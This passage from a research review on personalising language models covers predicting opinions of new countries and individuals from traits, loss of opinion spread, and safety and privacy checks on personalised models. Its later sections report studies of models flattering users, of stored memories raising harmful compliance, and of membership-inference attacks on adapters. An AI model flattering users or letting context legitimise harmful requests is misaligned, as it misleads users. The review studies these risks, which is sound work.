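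|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

On new questions, the model did as well for countries absent from training as for those in it. But most of the improvement from finetuning did not depend on which country the prompt named. For African countries and familiar questions, finetuning raised the score by 0.231, and 0.176 of that (76%) remained when the prompt named a random country. Naming the right country added the other 0.055, and only 0.032 on new questions. The share that doesn't depend on the country could be even larger, because naming a wrong country may mislead the model more than naming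 none.

The split depends on the starting model. Llama 3 without instruction tuning scored 0.768 on African countries and familiar questions before finetuning, since it had fewer systematic errors to correct. Finetuning raised the score to 0.858, and 61% of that smaller gain remained with a random country. On new questions about the same countries, the score rose by only 0.014.

New questions were much harder for the model than new countries. This makes sense because the model had seen how 46 other countries answered the familiar questions, and their typical answer is a good first guess for a new country. Cao and colleagues tested this guess by averaging the training countries' answers, and report a score of only 0.509 for Africa. That score is hard to believe because the finetuned model scored 0.826 with a random country, and an average over many countries should usually do at least as well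 as one picked at random. Until someone reruns this baseline, it is unclear how much the finetuned model adds to a simple average.

Cao and colleagues also found that every model they tested, finetuned or not, predicted less variation between countries in answers to the same question than real surveys showed. Finetuning made Llama 3's predictions slightly more varied but made those of the Instruct version less varied. The low variation between countries fits the small effect of naming the right country. A developer who relied on such a model before launching in Kenya would tend to underestimate how much Kenyan users differ from existing users.

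The general gains carry over to another survey. On Pew's Global Attitudes questions, finetuning improved Llama 3 Instruct from 0.613 to 0.755 for the medium-GDP countries, and from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries.

*Zhyper* (2025) also reports a small gap between seen and unseen countries. On a dataset that combines questions from these two surveys, one model trained on several cultures scored 81.9 out of 100 for countries in its training data and 81.0 for others. As with the reward models tested on PRISM, a small gap alone doesn't show that the model can predict much about opinions in unseen countries.

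### Using a few answers from the new group

A description is not always the only information available. A developer entering a new country could first put a short survey to some of its people. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, designed a system for this case. GPO, which also did well in Dong and colleagues' tests on simulated users, works as follows:

1. A frozen language model converts each question, together with one possible answer, into a vector x. The share of the group that chose this answer is y.
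2. A small separate network reads the pairs (x, y) for some of a group's questions and predicts y for the others.
3. Training repeats this for many groups, with a new random division of the questions each time.
4. For a new group, the network reads the answers to a few questions and predicts the rest, with no further training.

The training objective is to maximise

Σ log p(yᵢ | all the vectors x, the known shares y₁ … y_m)

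where m is the number of known pairs and the sum covers the remaining ones. The network has no information about the order of the known pairs, so shuffling them doesn't change its predictions.

Zhao and colleagues trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of 22 American groups and tested it on the rest, and did the same with 14 countries. Each new group supplied 15 or 20 answered questions. GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next best method for the American groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. That method, which finetuned the language model itself to use the same kind of examples, took about 4.7 times as long. For Nigeria, GPO improved with fewer than ten answered questions.

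With 80% of the American groups in training, GPO's average Wasserstein distance for new groups was about 0.054, half that of SubPOP's models. The two results aren't comparable, because GPO's training groups had answered the same questions as its test groups. The network could learn the typical answer to each question and use the new group's answers only to adjust it. SubPOP's models were tested on new questions and had no answers from the new group.

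In the same experiment, adding a description of the group lowered GPO's score slightly, from 0.946 to 0.926. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small network can't interpret the description of an unfamiliar group because it has no knowledge of the world. In SubPOP, the language model itself processes the description and can use its existing knowledge. Giving a finetuned language model both a description and a few of the group's answers seems promising. In the GPO experiments, putting a group's answers in the prompt without finetuning lowered scores, but those models date from 2023 and may have handled the format poorly.

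### Losing the spread of opinion within a country

A model can predict a country's most common answer and still miss how much its people disagree. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this on the World Values Survey. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion and general values, and the model gave a single answer. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the predicted answers vary as much as the real ones, and 0 means the model gives everyone the same answer.

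The most accurate model was Tulu 3, which has 70 billion parameters and is based on Llama 3.1. The table shows its results over the course of training. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and the other seven are in Africa, Asia and South America.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread kept, Western countries | Spread kept, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
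| Original Llama 3.1 | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After general preference training with DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After further DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss of spread happened during instruction tuning, before the model had trained on any survey. Survey training then made the model more accurate but narrowed the spread further. Only 11% of the spread remained for Nigeria. On whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, the final model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average Kenyan answer was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

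Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives one answer per person. If 60 of 100 people with the same description answer 2 and the other 40 answer 3, the best single guess is 2 for all 100. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser with these descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread on average. The model's predictions for the Western countries have more spread than the ideal guesser's would, and only those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya have less. However, sampling from the model's full distribution, instead of always taking its most likely answer, changed under 4% of its predictions. The model was therefore far too confident, and the single-answer format wasn't the only problem.

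The training method explains much of this. Ziaei used DPO, with each respondent's real answer as the preferred one and a different respondent's answer as the rejected one. Such training magnifies small majorities, especially when β is low. Ziaei set β to 0.05, so if people who share a description split 60–40, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the more common answer by about 3,300. Real training stops well short of this optimum but still pushes the model towards unanimity. Ordinary finetuning of a smaller model on the same survey reduced the ratio only from 0.73 to 0.68.

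Reinforcement learning with the wrong reward can be even worse. Ziaei rewarded the smaller model for each answer in proportion to how common the answer was in that country. A model maximizes this reward by always giving the most common answer, and the ratio fell to 0.21. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) proposes also rewarding the match between a group's predicted and real distributions, which should weaken that incentive.

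The ratio measures disagreement within each country, not differences between countries, although Ziaei writes in the subtitle that post-training and survey finetuning "erase cross-cultural variance". Ziaei held out six of the 21 questions but trained on all 12 countries, so the study does not test new groups. The results are still relevant to new groups because they show that a model's answers for a country can have almost no variety of opinion even when that country is in the training data.

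Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They finetuned four small models with LoRA on individual answers to three surveys, including the World Values Survey, and read the probability the models gave each option. They measured variety by the chance that two answers from the same group match. For example, if people split 50–50 on a question, two of their answers match 50% of the time. If a model predicts a 90–10 split, two answers drawn from it match 82% of the time, so the ratio of the model's match rate to the human one is 1.64.

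Before training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. Together with SubPOP's results, this suggests that finetuning can preserve disagreement if it trains the model to match the whole distribution. In SubPOP, training Llama 2 only on each group's most popular answer instead reduced its distance from 0.173 to just 0.163.

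The matching ratio doesn't measure whether the model predicts the right opinions, because predictions of 90–10 and 10–90 score the same. A median can also hide poor results for particular countries, such as Nigeria in Ziaei's tests. Skobelev and colleagues held out individual respondents rather than groups, so their results don't show whether a model would preserve the variety of answers in a new country. They also found that training on a small amount of data can make the ratio worse. One model began close to the human level, but its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.2 early in training before recovering. A developer with only a few hundred answers from a new country might have to stop training before the ratio recovers.

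## Predicting an individual's judgements from group traits

A model that predicts how retired teachers in Portugal answer a survey may not help a chatbot developer serve one retired teacher. When she signs up, the developer may know only traits such as her age, gender, race and education. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on other people's traits and judgements can predict the judgements of someone known only by such traits.

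### A test on five rating tasks

They combined five datasets that record these four traits for every annotator:

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Labels | New annotators in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 53 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | 25 |
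| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 297 |

In total, 2,614 annotators gave about 147,000 labels, on a three-point scale for safety and a five-point scale for the rest. Orlikowski and colleagues finetuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with LoRA to predict the label that a particular annotator gave a particular text. They compared four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's traits, the text with the annotator's identification number, and the text with both. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds.

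They also split the data in two ways. One split holds out texts, so every test annotator also appears in training. The other holds out annotators, so the model gets the test annotators' traits but none of their ratings. The second test is easier than predicting the judgements of a new group known only by a description, because the training data can include other people with the same traits.

For known annotators, adding traits improved the predictions a little on all five tasks. Adding the annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding traits as well made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither traits nor identification numbers gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. Traits could have helped here, unlike an unfamiliar number, because almost every text in this test also appeared in training with other people's ratings. The model could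 have learned, for example, that older women found a certain email rude.

All the annotators were American. The 30 runs show how much the scores vary between training runs, but some of the test sets contain few people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from traits.

### Rare traits as identifiers

If traits help with known annotators but not with new ones, the model may be using them to identify individuals. The sentiment data include only one Black woman in her seventies with a graduate degree. A model trained on her ratings can learn to associate that description with harsh judgements, for example, just as it could with the label "annotator 72". By contrast, 86 white women in their fifties with some college education share one description, so the model would have to learn what they have in common.

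Orlikowski and colleagues therefore compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique with those who had the most common combinations. Including traits improved predictions most for the unique annotators and brought no consistent gain for the others. This strongly suggests that the model had learned about particular people rather than about age, gender, race or education. They acknowledge that people with rare combinations may instead have had unusual experiences that affect their judgements more. The data can't rule this out, because no other annotator has the same combination to test the model on.

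Longer profiles make this problem worse. In the Pew data used by *Necessary for What?*, four traits uniquely identify 0.1% of respondents, while fifteen uniquely identify 95%. If a developer tests the model on users it was trained on, each added trait can therefore raise the score without teaching the model anything about groups.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, report gains that fit this pattern. They finetuned two small language models with LoRA and measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a positive example above a negative one. Traits raised AUC by 2.4 and 7.5 percentage points on the Reddit comments from the offensiveness task above, where the training and test sets shared annotators. The gains were 0.5 and 0.6 points on a hate-speech dataset where the test set had new annotators and new comments. Part of the difference may come from the models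 recognising individual annotators, but annotators also disagreed more on the Reddit data, which leaves more for traits to explain.

Traits can still carry some information about new people. Cai and Zafarani drew 1,400 random splits of the hate-speech data, each with test annotators who were not in the training data, and trained a simple classifier on each split. Traits tended to help more when annotators agreed in the training data but disagreed in the test data, and when there was more training data. In one favourable split, real traits raised AUC from 64.7% to 66.0%, while traits shuffled between annotators lowered it to 64.5%. The gain was also slightly larger when more of the test annotators' trait combinations had appeared in training, which suggests that traits may help less for people from groups that the training data don't cover.

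### Predictable groups, unpredictable members

These results don't necessarily contradict SubPOP, where a finetuned model predicted the opinions of new groups almost as well as those of its training groups. A group's overall opinions can be predictable even when the opinions of its individual members are not.

Suppose two groups of equal size rate chatbot answers on a five-point scale. One group's average is 2.9 and the other's is 3.1, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average of 3.0, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, while the variance within them is 1. The share of individual variation that the trait explains is

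0.01 / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 1%

If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random member of the group with the higher average has only a 56% chance of giving a higher rating than a random member of the other group. But a survey of 400 people from each group would reliably detect the difference, because the margin of error on each average is about 0.1.

The value of the trait depends on how many people's ratings the developer averages. For n people from one group, the expected squared error of a prediction is

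(error in the predicted group average)² + (variance within the group) / n

A system that ignores the trait predicts 3.0 for both groups, so its first term is 0.01. A system that uses the trait correctly has a first term of zero.

| People averaged | Squared error without the trait | Squared error with the trait | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 9% |
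| 100 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 91% |

SubPOP's task is like the bottom rows of this table, and predicting one annotator's rating is like the top row. The same model could do well on SubPOP's task and gain almost nothing from traits when predicting an individual rating.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what one person thinks from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) applied this term to models of annotators in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They added separate layers for different social groups to a model that detects toxic content, but this did not significantly improve its predictions of individual annotators' labels.

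### Traits and judgements of offensiveness

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (October 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the same statistical argument to explain why studies of traits disagree. They study three datasets in which several people judged whether each text was offensive. The first version of their system reads only the text, the second also reads the annotator's traits, and the third also reasons about how someone with those traits might react to the text. They tested the versions on nine models with prompting alone, and trained four of those models with finetuning followed by GRPO.

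The table gives averages across models and datasets. Individual accuracy gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive labels, so guessing scores 50%. The other columns show the mean squared error in the predicted share of people who find a text offensive.

| Models | Input | Individual accuracy | Group error | Population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Text only | 58.7% | 0.263 | 0.191 |
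| Prompted | Traits | 58.9% | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Prompted | Traits and reasoning | 58.8% | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Trained | Text only | 58.3% | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained | Traits | 58.0% | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Trained | Traits and reasoning | 56.5% | 0.181 | 0.075 |

Traits make almost no difference to predictions of individuals' judgements, with or without reasoning, which confirms the earlier finding. The lower score for trained models with reasoning comes mostly from one model. There is little to gain from traits because no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

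Wang and colleagues conclude that traits contain a signal that emerges when averaging removes the noise. This is plausible for groups, but it doesn't explain why the error fell most for the whole population, since estimating what everybody thinks of a text shouldn't require anyone's traits.

Much of the fall may be a side effect of the trained models always giving their most likely answer. A model that reads only the text therefore gives the same yes or no for every annotator. Suppose 40% of people find a post offensive. If the model answers no for all of them, its squared error on that share is 0.4² = 0.16. If adding profiles makes it answer yes for 20% of them, the error falls to 0.04, even if none of those people find the post offensive.

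Random profiles could therefore have produced part of the gain. Wang and colleagues didn't test random profiles for these results, but *Necessary for What?* did with survey questions. Giving the model a randomly chosen person's traits changed its population estimates about as much as giving it the respondent's own.

Two other results support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues scored the trained models only on predicting whether most people would find a text offensive, accuracy was 68.4% without traits and 68.6% with traits and reasoning. They also asked each model to estimate what share of people would be offended. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, had an average squared error of 0.029 without traits, compared with 0.037 for the trained models that used traits and reasoning.

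Reasoning helps a model use traits modestly. Models that were given traits but didn't reason about them usually predicted that the annotator would react like everyone else. When models reasoned, the differences they predicted matched the groups' general tendencies better. Only the prompted models with reasoning were significantly better than chance at predicting whether a group would react unusually to a particular text, and the margin was less than four percentage points. Some of the reasoning also relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

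Wang and colleagues tested groups absent from training once, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained without annotators who were from Oceania, from Brazil, aged 50 or over, or in two other categories. Individual accuracy was 55.6% for the absent groups and 54.6% for the others. Both scores are close to guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall. The squared error in predicting group averages was higher for the absent groups, at 0.310 compared with 0.255. Without results for a text-only model on the same groups, this test can't show whether traits improved predictions for the absent groups.

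### One trait, many cues

In these experiments, the model received correct, explicitly stated traits. A chatbot often has only a user's name or past conversations, and these cues may not have the same effect as a stated trait.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's age, gender and race to a language model. Four gave a name or the explicit trait, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The other two used past conversations, written by people or by language models. Seven models gave about 10.5 million responses to 1,666 questions. The questions included requests for medical advice and salary recommendations, where the researchers assumed that the trait shouldn't affect the answer.

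Models' answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and trait when the user's message stated the trait, in nine with real past conversations, and in only one with a name in the system prompt. For example, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only if the prompt stated their age.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, added dialect as a cue and ran 14.8 million prompts on three models. For each question, they measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue. The changes depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled. They correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users signalled by the same kind of cue, but only at about 0.66 between different cues for the same race.

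Weeber and colleagues report much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. Tonneau and colleagues correlated only the changes that cues made to the answers, so the two studies conflict less than these figures suggest.

One reason for the differences is that models often fail to infer the trait. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 prompts that presented users as Black and asked it to guess their race. It answered "Black" 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated the user's race, 9% to 36% of the time when the prompt used a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time when it used past conversations. Cues also bring in other information. A past conversation adds a topic and a good deal of text, and dialect changes the wording of the question.

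A developer who trains with explicit traits but will have only names or past conversations after launch should therefore test with those. Otherwise, the test will probably overstate how much the model adapts. It is safer to test several cues and report each separately, because the choice of cue can also change which group appears to receive more favourable answers. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, the group favoured under a single cue differed from the one favoured under the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

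### When a trait is enough

Traits are useful when a developer needs a group average, for example to choose default settings for a new market, but the model's estimates still need checking against real answers. In *Necessary for What?*, models that received respondents' traits and eight of their earlier answers reproduced 76% of the differences between groups in personal circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. They sometimes got the direction of a difference wrong. Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that providing an adequate retirement income is not the federal government's responsibility, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

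A trait predicts an individual's answer well only if it explains much of the variation in answers to that question. A developer can estimate this share from existing users before training anything, using the calculation from the two-group example. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), age, gender, education, income and left–right position together had a median correlation of 0.21 with people's answers within European countries, or about 4% of the variation. On the most predictable question, how people felt about their household income, the correlation was 0.47, or about 22%. A language model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.027 with individual answers, so it missed most of even this limited signal.

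In most other cases, the person's own answers are more useful than their traits. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of the people in each of several datasets and tested them on the other half. They compared three kinds of information about a new person: some of their past ratings, a short description of their values that a language model wrote from those ratings, and their traits. On the four largest datasets, past ratings were the most informative. The descriptions kept more than 70% of that information and generally beat traits, which added little except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

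Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few clusters by the values that best explained their ratings. On a dataset of judgements about toxic chatbot conversations, two such clusters predicted new people's ratings better than grouping them by country. A developer could therefore use a new user's first few answers to find people with similar values, even in other countries. Once the user has given enough answers, the developer can also use them to fit a personal reward, and adding traits then helps little. In *Necessary for What?*, adding traits reduced the error in individual predictions by only 1% to 3% once the model had eight of the person's answers.

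One answer from a person may not be enough to predict their other judgements. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of an evaluator's past judgements and asked them to predict that evaluator's other judgements. As a control, it also gave the models examples from other evaluators.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness, own examples | Harmlessness, others' examples | Helpfulness, own examples | Helpfulness, others' examples |
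|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

For harmlessness, one example of a person's own judgements was no better for predicting their other judgements than one example of someone else's, but eight were clearly better. Part of the advantage may come from learning which label a person uses most often. In a separate analysis, always guessing that label was right 50.2% of the time for harmlessness, slightly more than *PERSONAJUDGE*'s average of 49.0%. For helpfulness, *PERSONAJUDGE* did better than the guess, with 52.7% against 46.4%. Developers should compare any system that learns from a few answers with this guess, which takes almost no effort to make.

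## Checking what personalisation damages

A personalised model can please its user more and still get worse in ways that preference scores don't measure. Before release, a developer should test whether it has become less safe, worse at reasoning, unfair to users with unusual tastes, too quick to agree or likely to leak private data. The tests should compare it with the original model and with a pooled model trained on the same data. Without the pooled model, ordinary side effects of finetuning would look like effects of personalisation.

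### Safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues call the loss of general abilities the personalisation tax. To measure it, they took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, trained it further on users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench before and after. RewardBench consists of pairs of answers in which one is agreed to be better, such as a correct solution and a wrong one, or a refusal and a harmful reply. The score is the share of pairs in which the reward model rates the better answer higher.

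| Training data | Reward model | Users' choices predicted | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Before training | 65% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| TL;DR | Pooled | 63% | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| TL;DR | Separate model per user | 65% | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| Personal-LLM | Before training | 62% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Personal-LLM | Pooled | 73% | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Personal-LLM | Separate model per user | 77% | 88% | 83% | 94% |
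| P-SOUPS | Before training | 51% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 49% | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate model per user | 66% | 82% | 77% | 76% |

Dong and colleagues report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. However, the separate models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, and their only 20-point loss was in ordinary chat. A shared model that received each user's ID did worse. On P-SOUPS, it lost 22 points on safety and 30 on reasoning.

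The pooled model, which isn't personalised, lost more on safety and reasoning than the separate models on every dataset. The losses therefore seem to come from further training on these choices, not from personalisation itself. Pooling was especially harmful on P-SOUPS, probably because its users disagree about almost every pair, so the pooled model was trained on contradictory labels. On that dataset it lost 22 points on safety and predicted users' choices no better than chance.

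Dong and colleagues say that training on TL;DR did no damage because the dataset leaves little room for personalisation. The separate models also predicted TL;DR users' choices no better than the original model did, so training may have changed very little. But the damage doesn't depend only on how much the predictions improve. The separate models' predictions improved by 15 points on both of the other datasets, while their safety scores fell by 4 points on Personal-LLM and 10 on P-SOUPS.

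These are all reward models built on the older Llama 2. The closest recent measurement on a trained policy is in *PRISM-X* by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026). They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to chat with four versions of Llama 3.1, without telling them which was which. The first was the original model. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's choices, and the third with P-DPO, which also learns a vector for each user. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt.

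The four versions did not differ significantly in how often they refused requests. This is a weak test of safety, because the participants were discussing subjects such as their values and wellbeing, not asking for dangerous help. Kirk and colleagues didn't test reasoning. A developer still needs to test a personalised policy on harmful requests, mathematics and general knowledge.

These tests are necessary even if a user's history is harmless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which finetuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. It also describes SafeLoRA, a remedy that subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of the same model with it. The difference defines a set of directions that matter for safety. SafeLoRA projects a LoRA update onto these directions if the projected update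 would differ too much from the original. The developer needs both sets of weights, and the projection could remove some of what the adapter learned about the user.

Notes in the prompt can also weaken safety. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models memories of a user's ordinary conversations and then made harmful requests. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful answers rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 9.0% to as much as 30.9%. The increase was largest when the memories and the request covered related subjects, which suggests that the memories made the request look innocent.

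An adapter trained on the same conversations might have the same effect, but Guo and colleagues didn't test one. Their remedy has the model check whether memories are making a harmful request look legitimate. This check would be harder to use with an adapter, because the prompt would contain no memories to check.

A developer with a private adapter for every user can't run a full set of tests on each one. If 300 randomly chosen adapters all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the adapters would fail. Among a million adapters, almost 10,000 could still be unsafe. The result applies only to the population sampled, so a developer entering a new country should test a new sample there.

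### Users hidden by the average

If accuracy falls by 40 points for one of eight users, the average falls by only 5 points, and modest gains for the other seven can cancel that out. In Personal-LLM, the majority vote matches one simulated user's choices only 33% of the time. The table shows how accurately Dong and colleagues' reward models predicted this user's choices, and their average accuracy across all eight users, weighted equally.

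| Reward model | Average | Minority user | Lowest of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 72% | 35% | 58% |
| VPL | 72% | 35% | 58% |
| GPO | 72% | 81% | 46% |
| Separate model per user | 81% | 71% | 73% |
| Personalised model by Li and colleagues | 84% | 57% | 83% |

The pooled model, VPL and GPO have the same average accuracy, but GPO is right about the minority user more than twice as often as the others. GPO's accuracy is also below 50% for two other users. VPL's accuracy equals the pooled model's for all eight users, so VPL probably learned nothing about individuals here, unless the published table contains a copying error.

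Li and colleagues' model has the best average but is right about the minority user only 57% of the time. Always predicting the opposite of the majority's choice would be right 67% of the time. The model probably does poorly on this user because it also learns from other users, which makes it more accurate for people with common tastes but less accurate for someone with unusual ones.

A developer could switch users whom the shared model serves badly to a separate model, but a separate model needs far more choices from a user than most people ever make. GPO needs less data from each user, but on P-SOUPS it did no better than chance. P-GRPO is a method for training a policy that is designed to reduce the dominance of majority tastes.

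With real users, one person's low score may be due to chance, because each person has few test pairs. It is better to use the training choices to identify people who often disagree with the majority, then report their combined accuracy on the test choices. At 65% accuracy and 12 test pairs per person, the standard error is about 14 percentage points for one person and 1.4 for a group of 100.

### Flattery and false beliefs

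People often like to hear that they are right, so training on their approval may teach a model to agree with them when it shouldn't. Researchers call this sycophancy. A personal reward could make it worse, because no one else's judgements balance the user's own.

*PRISM-X* provides the most direct evidence on trained weights. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, and the two versions trained on participants' choices together averaged 0.5 points higher than the other two. The personalised version had the highest score, 3.09. The 0.5-point increase covers both trained versions, so it doesn't show how much came from learning individual preferences.

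With length and other traits held constant, participants rated answers 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy. An increase of 0.5 therefore corresponds to about 1.1 points. The trained versions led the other two by about 7 points in total, and more specific answers were worth about 2.2 points, so sycophancy was only a modest part of the trained versions' appeal.

The benefit of learning about individuals was also small. Participants rated the personalised version 5.8 points higher than the original model but only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one. The version with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the original, largely because its answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small models and didn't optimise the prompts. All the participants had contributed to the training data, so these results are for known users.

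*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested training for warmth, a trait that many users might reward. The training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. It was the same for everyone, but an adapter for someone who always picks the warmer answer could raise error rates similarly.

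*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tests both trained weights and prompts on the same 3,298 messages from invented users, written to elicit agreement when a model should correct or qualify a claim. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using scores from a judge model. The trained model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to encourage flattery. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

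The prompt-based test placed a profile of the invented user directly before the message. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. The larger effect doesn't prove that prompts are riskier than training, because the models were different and the judge's scores weren't personal. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, but finds no increase from user context in GPT 5.1.

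Some groups of users reward flattery more than others. When someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, who came from five countries, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Training a model on each user's preferences might therefore teach it to flatter some users and challenge others.

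A user's history can also distort factual answers. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated learners using small language models, which asked larger models for help with questions they couldn't answer alone. The small models' final accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model had a user's history in its prompt. Real learners might catch some of the mistakes, and the experiment didn't test adapters.

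A developer can check an adapter for damage by asking the model questions with known answers. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) uses law and philosophy questions, first on their own and then with pressure towards a random wrong answer. It runs both versions with and without a user profile. A test of an adapter should compare results with the user's own adapter, another user's adapter and no adapter. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds questions about past events that never happened, to see whether the model confirms them.

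Sun and colleagues' remedy uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the user's history is distorting an answer and, if so, reduces or removes that history's influence. If the personalisation is in an adapter, a developer could switch the adapter off for factual questions. But many questions mix fact and taste, as when someone who asks about a medicine needs accurate facts but may also want them in the style they prefer.

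Other effects appear only with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed changed mainly because of repeated use, not because of the personal information in its prompt. A developer who tracks users after launch therefore needs a control group that uses an unpersonalised model.

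### What a personal adapter can reveal

Keeping the adapter on the user's phone avoids a central store of personal data, but the adapter is itself personal data. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the adapter concentrates private information in a file of a few megabytes, which an attacker could copy.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the risk of membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models usually predict their training texts better than other texts, and comparing the adapted model with the public base model makes this difference easier to detect. On three datasets, the best attacks on Llama 2 reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

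The attacker must already have both the adapter and the text, so the attack can confirm a suspicion but doesn't recover unknown messages. Confirming that a medical question is in someone's history could still harm that person. Ran and colleagues chose settings that avoided overfitting, but a personal adapter may train repeatedly on a few dozen records, so it may leak more than the adapters in their experiment.

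A developer can run the same attacks before release, using some of the user's records that were kept out of the training data as a comparison. Two defences reduced the leak while keeping the model useful, though neither guarantees privacy. One was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, and the other was leaving certain layers untrained.

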